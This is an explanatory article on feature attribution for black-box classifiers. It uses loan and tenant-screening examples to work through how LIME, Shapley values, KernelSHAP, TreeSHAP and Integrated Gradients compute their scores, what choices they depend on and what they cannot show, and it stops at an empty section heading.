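# Feature attribution for black-box classifiers: how it works and what it cannot show

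## What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that describes one output of a computer model. Each number belongs to one of the model's inputs, such as a person's income, a word or a pixel, and represents that input's share in producing the output. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) traces the popularity of such lists to the human tendency to credit outcomes to specific factors. Financial firms commonly use them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81 per cent of the firms using AI applied some method of explaining it. The most common methods were feature importance (72 per cent) and SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods (64 per cent).

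Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan of £15,000. The lender's model takes six facts about the applicant and returns an estimated 24 per cent chance of default. The lender refuses everyone whose estimate is 20 per cent or more. The refusal comes with a bar chart that starts at 14 per cent, the model's average estimate over all applicants, and each bar adds or subtracts some percentage points.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution (points) |
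|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | £15,000 | £10,000 | +5 |
| Annual income | £22,000 | £30,000 | +4 |
| Credit score | 620 | 680 | +3 |
| Credit applications in the past year | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Years in current job | 7 | 3 | −2 |
| Existing debt | £1,000 | £3,000 | −1 |

The six bars sum to 10, which is the gap between 14 and 24.

Each row of the table is a feature, meaning one input of the model. The model is a classifier, a function that takes a list of features and returns a class ("will default") or a score for a class (24 per cent). The refusal also depends on where the lender set the cut-off. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) stresses the difference between denying credit and predicting default. A lender may accept a risky borrower at a high enough interest rate. The bars divide up the score rather than the refusal. *Local Additive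 Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. The method compares this case with a reference, which is the average applicant in the table.

A lender often needs a second tool to describe its own model because the model is a black box, which people can study only by watching what goes in and what comes out. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, repeat the common distinction between models whose owners keep the workings secret and models whose workings are too complex for anyone to follow. A lender can face both problems at once. In the Bank of England survey, a third of all AI applications came from outside suppliers, and 46 per cent of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a partial understanding of it.

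### One procedure reasons about another

The classifier reasons about the applicant. It starts from six facts and ends with an estimate about a person. The attribution method reasons about the classifier. It starts from the classifier's behaviour and ends with a description of the classifier, and at no point does it form a view on whether this person would repay. (Reasoning here means only that a procedure goes from inputs to a conclusion.)

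In computer science, meta-reasoning means reasoning about reasoning. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, describe three levels: a ground level where things happen, an object level that reasons about them, and a meta-level that monitors and controls the object level. The monitoring can include explaining the object level's choices. Their main case is a system that monitors itself. One of their examples is Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that kept a trace of its decisions and passed it to a second process that diagnosed failures. A method that explains a black box has no such trace, so it has to infer what mattered from the outputs.

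*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, treats any explanation of a prediction as a model. A simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a separate explanation model, which the paper defines as any interpretable approximation of the original. For the methods the paper studies, the explanation model is a sum with one term per feature. The applicant's attribution, 14 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 − 2 − 1, is therefore a small model of the classifier, and it can misrepresent the classifier even when the classifier is right about the applicant.

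Sometimes the second model is as complex as the first. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) freezes an image classifier, the "Explanandum", and trains another neural network, the "Explainer", to mark which regions of a picture account for each class. This is fast because it takes only one pass through the Explainer, but it leaves the user with two networks whose inner workings nobody can read. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) computes how much one feature influences the attribution of another, and applies this to language models, image-text matching systems and image generators.

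An explanation always leaves some of the reasoning to the reader. Sokol and Flach define explainability as using background knowledge to reason about transparent insights into a system, and they allow either the explaining tool or the person to do the reasoning. A person can follow a small decision tree unaided but needs an algorithm's help with a deep one. In the bar chart, the method provides "+4 for income", but the applicant has to know that this means four points compared with the average of everyone who applied.

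Programs have explained their conclusions since the expert systems of the 1970s. MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Neural networks have no such rules, and in the 1990s researchers tried to extract approximate ones. Around 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a game's winnings among its players, to a model's inputs. LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one case. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods had the same form.

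### Four questions and one chart

People take a chart like the applicant's as the answer to at least four questions: what the model computed, what would change its output, what causes defaults, and whether the refusal was right. Attribution methods are designed to answer only the first, and the answer depends on the comparison group. If the lender compared the applicant with approved borrowers, whose average income might be £36,000, the income bar could grow from 4 points to 7 with no change in the model or the applicant. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who reports the numbers should report the assumptions too.

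A feature attribution does not show what would change the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a chart on which income and loan amount are the two largest factors in a refusal. The weights don't show whether changing either one would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fail. In the loan example, we can assume for simplicity that the lender's model is a plain weighted sum, so that bringing a feature to its average removes exactly its bar. Asking for £10,000 would then bring the estimate to 19 per cent, and the lender would approve. Raising income to £30,000 would bring it to 20 per cent, and the lender would still refuse. If the cut-off were 16 per cent instead, neither change would be enough alone, but the two together would be. The chart would be the same in both cases because it doesn't include the cut-off. If the model is not a weighted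 sum, subtracting the bars may give the wrong estimate, and the only way to find out what a change would do is to run the model on the changed inputs.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that the causes of a program's decision are easier to find than the causes of natural events, since anyone with access can alter an input and watch the output. But this shows only what affects the program's output. For instance, three credit applications in a year may be a symptom of money trouble, and deleting one from the file would lower the program's estimate by a point but would not resolve the trouble. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these have a causal meaning only under assumptions that people rarely state. The terminology is also inconsistent, since Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that inputs "cause" decisions,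 while Sokol and Flach would reserve the word for findings drawn from a causal model.

Even specialists can easily confuse the question about the model with the question about the world. In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) made artificial data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise, so they knew the true order of importance. They fitted four kinds of model, applied four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, and repeated the exercise 500 times. When the features were independent, the methods recovered the true order almost perfectly. When the features were mildly correlated, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, typical agreement between the estimated and true rankings fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order. In some runs it was negative.

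Cickovic and Serafino interpret this as a failure to find the true drivers of the model's behaviour, but they scored the attributions against the rule that generated the data. When features are correlated, a model can use one in place of another and still predict well, and an attribution that reported this correctly would score worse. The experiment is a good reason not to read a chart as an account of what drives defaults. It is weaker evidence that the chart misdescribes the model, because the comparison cannot separate the method's errors from the model's substitutions.

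The chart doesn't show whether the refusal was right, which is probably what the applicant cares about most. Suppose the applicant earns £32,000 but a clerk typed £22,000. The chart would describe the computation accurately, but the decision would still be a mistake. With the correct income, the same weighted sum would have given an income bar of −1 and an estimate of 19 per cent, and the loan would have been approved. Nothing in the chart marks the income bar as faulty. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly argues that explanations listing changes that would reverse a decision are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation.

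Other wrongs do not show up in an attribution chart. Cickovic and Serafino give the example of the Apple Card, where women in 2019 appeared to get lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. A chart with one bar per input cannot have a bar for gender. Someone has to compare outcomes across many customers to find out whether other inputs stood in for gender, and they need a standard of fairness from outside the model to call the result unfair.

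### Attribution and its neighbours

The applicant's chart is a local explanation, which covers a single case. A global explanation describes how the model works overall. One example is the general ranking of features that the Bank of England survey calls feature importance. A feature's importance can differ between the two. Income may rank first for the whole loan book but still have a bar of zero for an applicant whose income is exactly average.

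Methods also differ in the access they need. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP only feed the model altered inputs and record the outputs, so they work on a supplier's product whose internals the lender cannot inspect. Integrated Gradients uses the model's slopes, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes slightly. Slopes exist in neural networks but are of little use in gradient boosting models, whose output moves in steps because they add up many small decision trees. Gradient boosting was the most common model type in the Bank of England survey, with 32 per cent of uses.

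A counterfactual explanation differs in form from an attribution. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) contrasts "why" explanations (Alice cannot have the loan because her income is $20,000) with "why not" explanations, which describe how the decision could be changed. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs such that changing all of them changes the decision but changing only some of them does not. Under the weighted sum and the 20 per cent cut-off, loan amount alone is such a set. Income and credit score together are another, because setting both to their averages gives 17 per cent and changing only one is not enough. One refusal can therefore have several counterfactual explanations, each complete on its own. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list two other families of explanation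 methods: those that approximate the model over a region of inputs, and those that look for the training examples that influenced a prediction. The families overlap, and LIME is both an approximation and an attribution method.

Some models don't need a separate attribution method. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from the reference, as *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) sets out. If each £1,000 of income below the average adds half a point, an income £8,000 below average adds 4 points, and anyone who has the weights can check this. People can still misunderstand a model they can read. Sokol and Flach cite work by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training took the feature at the top of a decision tree for the most important one.

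### Who asks, and what they want to know

An engineer usually wants to find a fault. Chen and colleagues describe a data scientist who suspects that an image model relies on the player to detect tennis rackets. An attribution that highlights the player is a useful lead on this narrow question. They compare such tools to an X-ray or a heart monitor, which help with particular problems but don't give a doctor a general understanding of the patient. They criticise researchers in the field for optimising for narrow technical goals and then advertising broad uses such as "trust".

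A loan officer deciding whether to act on this output or override it needs some idea of when the model goes wrong. An auditor examines the whole model and the data behind it, not just a single case. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues, 2024) argues that current methods are unfit for that kind of quality control. It argues that popular methods cannot reliably answer important questions about a model, its training data or a particular input.

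The applicant may want recourse, which means changing something about themselves or their request to get a different decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues think that "below-average income" may be a reasonable answer for a manager who wonders why the application failed, but that an applicant who wants the loan may be better served by a comparison with similar applicants the lender approved. Or the applicant may want contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong and asking the lender to reverse it. For this purpose, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes letting people try a limited number of their own "what if" cases on the model. The applicant with the mistyped income could enter £32,000 and see an approval, but only if they already suspected that the income on file was wrong.

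## How the main methods compute their scores

The six bars in the loan example are easy to compute because the lender's model is a weighted sum, in which each feature adds its own amount regardless of the other five. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would return the same six bars for this model if they compared the applicant with the same average. Their scores start to differ when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

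Attribution methods can produce different scores for the same prediction, even when every score is calculated correctly. Suppose a landlord's screening tool looks at whether someone has a job (1 or 0) and whether they have a clean rental record (1 or 0), and returns 1 only if both are 1. For a person with both, (1,1), the output is 1, and it would be 0 if either were missing. Depending on the method, the two features receive scores of 1/2 and 1/2, 3/8 and 3/8, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1.

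### LIME

A complicated classifier may behave simply near any one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME on this idea. The method has five steps:

1. LIME describes the case in parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels. Each part has a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent. The classifier itself may use quite different features.
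2. LIME switches off parts at random, often thousands of times. An absent word drops out of the text, and an absent patch turns grey.
3. It runs the classifier on each altered version and records the score.
4. It weights each version by its closeness to the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum of the switches to the recorded scores and lets at most K parts have a nonzero weight. The fitted weights are the attribution.

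In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered versions z, where f(z) is the classifier's score and g(z) is the surrogate's. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω penalizes complexity, and LIME makes it infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero weights. Finding the exact minimum under that limit takes too long, so LIME first picks K parts with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by ordinary least squares.

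The landlord's tool has only four possible inputs, so LIME can try them all. Suppose first that all four count equally. The slope for the job is the average output with a job minus the average output without one:

(0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1/2

The slope for the record is also 1/2. A least-squares fit passes through the average output (1/4) at the average input (1/2, 1/2), so the intercept is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. The surrogate is therefore −1/4 + job/2 + record/2. It is off by 1/4 at every input, and each feature's attribution is 1/2.

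Closeness weights change the scores. If each switched-off feature multiplies a version's weight by 1/4, the four weights are 1, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/16, and the best fit becomes −0.64 + 0.8 × job + 0.8 × record. If the multiplier is t, both slopes equal 1/(1 + t). They approach 1/2 in a very wide neighbourhood (t near 1) and 1 in a very narrow one (t near 0), so the user can move both scores anywhere between those values by changing σ alone.

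The limit K also affects the scores. With K = 1 and equal weights, one feature gets 1/2 and the other gets 0. The two features play identical roles, so which one LIME keeps depends only on sampling noise or column order.

LIME can still help reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94 per cent of held-out posts right. For one post, the words LIME picked out included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would not hold elsewhere, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

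Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits built into LIME. First, the switches may be unable to represent what the classifier uses. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Second, if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it well. LIME can measure how well the surrogate fits the altered versions, so software could show that measurement beside the bars.

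### Shapley values

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Write v(S) for the profit when the group S turns up. The Shapley value of employee i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i) − v(S) )

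Here d is the number of employees, |S| is the size of the group S, and the sum runs over every group that leaves out i. The last bracket is the extra profit when i joins the group. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also gives the formula in a more intuitive form. Employees arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the increase in profit their arrival brings, averaged over all orders. The factor in front of the bracket is the share of those orders in which exactly the employees in S arrive before i.

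Replacing employees with features raises a difficulty, because a classifier cannot run on half its inputs. The landlord's tool has no output for "has a job, record unknown". Someone has to supply a rule for what the output counts as when only some features are known, and this rule is the value function. Three are common:

- The single-reference value function fills in each absent feature from one fixed input, such as (0,0).
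- The marginal value function fills in the absent features from many reference cases, drawn independently of the known features, and averages the outputs.
- The conditional value function also averages, but draws the absent features only from cases that share the known values.

The value v(S) of a feature set S can be defined in three ways: v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere), v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)] or v(S) = E[f(X) given that X matches x on S]. Here f is the classifier's output, x is the explained case, r is the fixed reference and X is a random case from the reference data.

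An older method trains a separate classifier on every subset of features, so it doesn't have to fill in values for the features left out. This soon becomes impossible as features are added, and Chen and colleagues object that the retrained classifiers are not the one that needs explaining.

In the landlord's tool, a uniform reference makes all four inputs equally likely, so the average output is 1/4 when nothing is known. When only the job is known, the person has a clean record half the time, so the average output is 1/2. It is also 1/2 when only the record is known, and it is 1 when both are known. The job adds 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 if it arrives first and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 if it arrives second, so its score, averaged over the two orders, is 3/8. The record also scores 3/8, and the two scores sum to 3/4, the difference between this output and the average output with nothing known.

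A single reference gives other answers:

| Reference | Nothing known | Job known | Record known | Both known | Job's score | Record's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four inputs equally likely | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Against (0,0), each feature contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so each gets 1/2. Against (1,0), the comparison person already has a job, so only the record can account for the difference. The job's scores in the four single-reference rows average (1/2 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/8, which is its score in the top row. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that a marginal Shapley value is always the average of the single-reference values.

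### Marginal or conditional

The two averaging rules agree under the uniform reference because having a job and having a clean record are independent there. Real features are rarely independent. Suppose that out of every four people in the reference data, two have neither feature, one has only a job and one has both, so nobody has a clean record without a job. When neither feature is known, the output averages 1/4.

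Under the marginal rule, knowing only the job gives 1/4, since a quarter of people have a clean record. Knowing only the record gives 1/2, since half of people have a job. The job's score is half of (1/4 − 1/4) plus half of (1 − 1/2), or 1/4. The record's score is half of (1/2 − 1/4) plus half of (1 − 1/4), or 1/2.

Under the conditional rule, knowing that the person has a job gives 1/2, because half of those with a job have a clean record. Knowing that the person has a clean record gives 1, because everyone with a clean record has a job. The scores become 1/8 for the job and 5/8 for the record, although the tool, the person and the reference data are the same as before.

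Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule, then suggested assuming independent features to make the computation easier, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal rule. Researchers still disagree about which is right. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) supports the conditional rule by pointing out that a conditional expectation is the best guess by the usual squared-error standard, and cites an argument that only this rule is consistent with the axioms of probability. The marginal rule also runs the classifier on unrealistic inputs, such as the person in the example above with a clean record and no job, a combination that does not occur in the data.

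Chen and colleagues note that the marginal rule can show which of two correlated features the classifier actually uses, whereas the conditional rule may credit both. They recommend the marginal rule for learning how the classifier treats its inputs and the conditional rule for learning what information the output depends on. This seems right, because an engineer fixing the landlord's tool needs to know which column it reads, while an auditor may want to know whether the tool's output tracks a protected characteristic through other columns.

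The conditional rule is also much harder to apply. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone 5.879 feet tall. A data set will contain hardly anyone else of exactly that height, so there is almost nobody to average over. The alternatives are to include people of similar height, to assume that the data follow a bell curve, or to train another model to predict the missing values or the missing output. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the same problem, that the conditional distribution is usually unknown. Each approach can introduce errors, and the true conditional values needed to check for them are available only for artificial data sets.

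### The axioms

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from a theorem that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953. Once someone has fixed the value function, only one way of scoring satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness (game theorists call it efficiency): the scores sum to the value with everything known minus the value with nothing known.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
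- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also offers a quick way to find the scores. Any value function is a sum of all-or-nothing games, each of which has a fixed value if every member of some group is present and zero otherwise. In each game, outsiders score zero by the dummy axiom, and members split the value equally by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, a feature's total score is the sum of its scores in these games. Under the uniform reference, the landlord's tool has a starting value of 1/4, plus 1/4 if the job is known, 1/4 if the record is known, and another 1/4 if both are. The job's score is its own 1/4 plus half of the shared 1/4, which is 3/8.

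Lundberg and Lee proved a version of this result for explanation models that are sums with one term per feature. They require that the sum match the classifier's output on the explained case (local accuracy) and that absent features get zero (missingness). If the classifier changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, the feature's score must not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values meet all three conditions, so LIME, with its own choice of weights, must break local accuracy or consistency. The equal-weight surrogate for the landlord's tool breaks local accuracy because it gives 3/4 at (1,1), while the tool gives 1.

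These theorems take the value function as given, so they give no reason to prefer one row of the table above over another. Every row satisfies all four axioms. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing an axiom about the value function with the same axiom about the classifier. In the row for (1,0), for example, the job gets zero because it adds nothing to any subset when the reference person already has one, even though the classifier uses the job.

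Someone could also reject an axiom such as completeness, which is convenient for a bar chart but optional. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, drops completeness and averages a feature's contributions with equal weight on every subset. With two features it agrees with the Shapley value. If the landlord also demanded a guarantor, so that the tool required three 1s, each feature would matter only when the other two were present, which is one subset out of four. With (0,0,0) as the baseline, the Banzhaf scores would be 1/4 each, summing to 3/4, while the Shapley scores would be 1/3 each, summing to 1.

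### Estimating Shapley values

The exact formula needs the value of every subset of features. Six features have 64 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so most software estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

The simplest estimate averages each feature's contribution over random arrival orders. For the landlord's tool with the uniform reference, one random order gives 1/4 to whichever feature comes first and 1/2 to the other. The two always sum to 3/4, so the total is right even when the split is wrong. After 100 orders the typical error in each score is about 0.0125, and halving it takes four times as many orders. Pairing each order with its reverse reduces the error, and with only two features a single pair gives each its exact score of 3/8.

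KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method from Lundberg and Lee, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. They proved that the regression returns exact Shapley values if it drops the complexity penalty, covers every subset and uses the weight

π(z) = (d − 1) / ( C(d,s) × s × (d − s) )

where s is the number of features present and C(d,s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the surrogate to match the value function at both ends. For the landlord's tool under the uniform reference, the surrogate must therefore start at 1/4 and end at 1, so the two scores must sum to 3/4. The two remaining subsets, job alone and record alone, have equal weight and would each like a score of 1/4. The closest the regression can get is to share the excess equally, and the result is 3/8 each.

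For the loan applicant's six features, KernelSHAP's weight is 1/6 for a subset with one feature present, 1/24 with two and 1/36 with three, then rises back to 1/6 with five. LIME's weights only fall as more features go missing. KernelSHAP therefore gives as much weight to versions that share only one feature with the applicant as to versions that differ in only one, so its surrogate is less local than LIME's.

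Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three boosted-decision-tree models for which they could compute the true single-reference scores. On the models with 10 and 79 features, KernelSHAP converged fastest when it paired each subset with its complement. On the model with 280 features, two adaptive methods, which concentrate their samples on the features with the most variable contributions, did better. Adding 100 features that the model ignored slowed convergence, but affected the adaptive methods least.

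*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a faster method for decision trees. It moves down each tree once, tracking the proportion of feature subsets of each size that would reach each leaf, without listing the subsets. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that product is about 230,000, however many features the data set has.

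TreeSHAP has two versions. The interventional version computes marginal scores exactly for a given set of reference cases. The path-dependent version approximates conditional scores from the structure of the tree. When the tree splits on an absent feature, this version follows both branches and weights each by how many training cases went down it.

This approximation can be poor. Suppose the landlord's tool is a tree that splits first on the job and then on the record, trained on the uneven data above. When only the record is known, the path-dependent method averages over both branches of the job split, each with half the cases, and gets 1/2. The true conditional value is 1, because everyone with a clean record has a job. As a result, the job and the record score 3/8 each, instead of 1/8 for the job and 5/8 for the record. If the tree split on the record first, the scores would be 0 for the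 job and 3/4 for the record, even though the two trees return the same output for every input.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP do not use a neural network's gradient, which is the list of its output's slopes at one point, one for each feature. A single backward pass through the network can compute all of these slopes.

The landlord's tool has no slopes because it has only four possible inputs, but a network that learned the same rule would also give outputs for values between them. The simplest smooth version is f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is the job and x₂ is the record. Its slope in x₁ is x₂ and its slope in x₂ is x₁, so the gradient at (1,1) is (1,1). This is a reasonable description of what happens near (1,1), where a small reduction in either feature lowers the output by the same amount. But the gradient does not divide the output between the features, because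 the scores sum to 2 and the output is 1.

Slopes can also miss a feature completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, whose output equals x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. Going from x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so x gets a score of zero. This violates the paper's sensitivity axiom, which requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and their outputs differ.

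Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along the straight line from the reference r to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (slope of f in xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r)) dα

For the landlord's smooth tool and the reference (0,0), the line passes through the points (α, α). The slope in each feature is α at those points, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2. Since xᵢ − rᵢ is 1, each feature gets 1/2. From the reference (1,0), the line passes through the points (1, α). The job does not change along this line, so it gets 0, and the slope in the record is always 1, so the record gets 1. Averaging over the four references in the table again gives each feature 3/8.

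Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness because adding up slopes along a path recovers the total change in output. Users can therefore check the numerical approximation by comparing the sum of the scores with that change. Software replaces the integral with a sum over m steps, which in this example gives each feature (m + 1)/(2m). One step gives each feature 1, which is the gradient at (1,1). Twenty steps give 0.525 each, for a total of 1.05 when it should be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

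Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks which compute the same function get the same scores, even if the networks are built differently. They call this implementation invariance. Slopes have this property because they depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation instead pass the output backwards through the network layer by layer, using their own rules. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks that receive different scores under either method.

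But this axiom does not cover a problem that arises when a classifier's features can only be 0 or 1. The function x₁² × x₂ also agrees with the landlord's rule at all four possible inputs. Along the line from (0,0) its slopes are 2α² and α², so Integrated Gradients gives the job 2/3 and the record 1/3. The two smooth functions agree on every real applicant, but their attribution scores differ because the functions return different values at fractional inputs, such as a job value of 0.6, which no applicant can have.

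Integrated Gradients could use a path other than the straight line. A path that switches the job first and then the record gives the job a score of 0 and the record a score of 1, since the job changes while the record is still 0. Switching them in the opposite order gives the job 1 and the record 0, and averaging the two paths gives the single-reference Shapley scores of 1/2 each. So the Shapley method and Integrated Gradients use the same kind of sum along different paths. They agree on x₁ × x₂ but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with reference (0,0) and input (1,3). The first number is smaller all along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley scores are 1/2 each. They call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

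The original argument for using a straight line in Integrated Gradients was that no other single path always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement theorems, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies a different set of axioms. One set consists of linearity, completeness, dummy and a condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity. These theorems give the method a stronger justification, but they all take the reference as given.

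### What the user has to choose

Most people who make attribution charts don't implement these formulas themselves. They call a function in a software package and use its default settings.

The choice of reference can change a feature's score from zero to a nonzero value. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with an all-zeros reference. A man's gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if men are coded as 1. Using the average as the reference removes this problem for linear models, but the average gender may be half male and half female, a value that no one in the data has. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture, for which a classifier's output score is close to zero. With this reference, black pixels always get a score of zero, no matter how much the classifier relies on them.

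KernelSHAP uses the marginal rule for its value function by default. According to the documentation of RAPIDS, a collection of data-science software for graphics processors, users should supply a background data set that stands in for missing features. The R package *kernelshap* uses 200 background rows by default. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional rule as the standard one in the field, so readers cannot tell from the term "SHAP values" alone which rule was used.

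The neighbourhood matters most for LIME. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) made artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the cases into six groups, and three features determined the outcome within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. With the default neighbourhood width, which is based on the spread of the training data, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the groups and often missed those that determined the outcome within a group. For one case, they cut the width to a tenth, and LIME selected the right three features. The selected features also varied between runs because LIME samples at random, though on data about criminal defendants they were nearly the same each time.

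Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, count an attribution as valid only if the method builds it from unaltered data. LIME fails this test because it invents neighbours, and the usual versions of SHAP fail it because they paste the explained person's values into other people's records. Li and Ting instead compare how common a feature's value is inside and outside the predicted class. Under the uniform reference, everyone the landlord's tool accepts has a job, as does a third of those it rejects, so simple frequencies would give the job a score of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP describe the classifier over all possible inputs, but think this has little practical use. They may be underestimating its use, because someone who wants to know how a classifier will treat unusual applicants has a good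 reason to try inputs that the data do not contain.

The choice of path matters less in practice, because Integrated Gradients normally uses a straight line. Sarpong and Commey describe variants that bend the path around regions where the slopes are close to zero, or that go from a blurred picture to a sharp one. Every path gives the same total, but the choice of path can change how that total is divided among the features.

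The number of samples is the easiest choice to overlook. The SHAP package's documentation gives a default of 2,048 model evaluations plus two for each feature. For the loan applicant, that is 2,060 evaluations, far more than the 64 subsets. With 12 or more features, there are more subsets than evaluations, so the scores are estimates. The *kernelshap* package computes exact scores for up to eight features by default and samples above that. A bar chart doesn't show whether the scores are exact or estimated unless someone adds error bars.

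Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any attribution, and illustrate it with a credit-risk model:

| | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model and the output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default for one record |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing before display | 14 columns of the data set |
| 3 | The reference | 1,000 rows from the training data |
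| 4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Marginal |
| 5 | The path, or how the method covers the subsets | TreeSHAP's exact computation |
| 6 | Which axioms hold and which do not | Completeness, symmetry, dummy, linearity, missingness and consistency hold |
| 7 | Approximation error, number of samples, random seeds | Exact, no sampling error |
| 8 | Whether the scores change when someone scrambles the model or its training labels | They change almost completely under a scrambled model |
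| 9 | A measure of fidelity and a measure of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity measures the error in using the scores to predict how adding noise to the inputs changes the output, so lower values are better.

The first five items would be enough to distinguish every set of scores computed above for the landlord's tool, and they take almost no effort to write down. The later items take more work, and the example does not satisfy two of them. It gives no measure of stability, which is the ninth item, and it reports no sampling error, even though the 1,000 reference rows are a sample and a different 1,000 would change the bars slightly. Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

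## Why the scores are approximations, and whether an approximation can explain

An attribution can meet every item on the checklist from Sarpong and Commey and still misdescribe the classifier. Some of the error comes from compression, because a few numbers replace a large table of outputs. The additive form adds to it, because a sum of separate contributions cannot express a rule in which features act together. Estimation adds further error, because software uses samples to approximate averages that are too large to compute in full. More computing power reduces only the estimation error.

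### Compression

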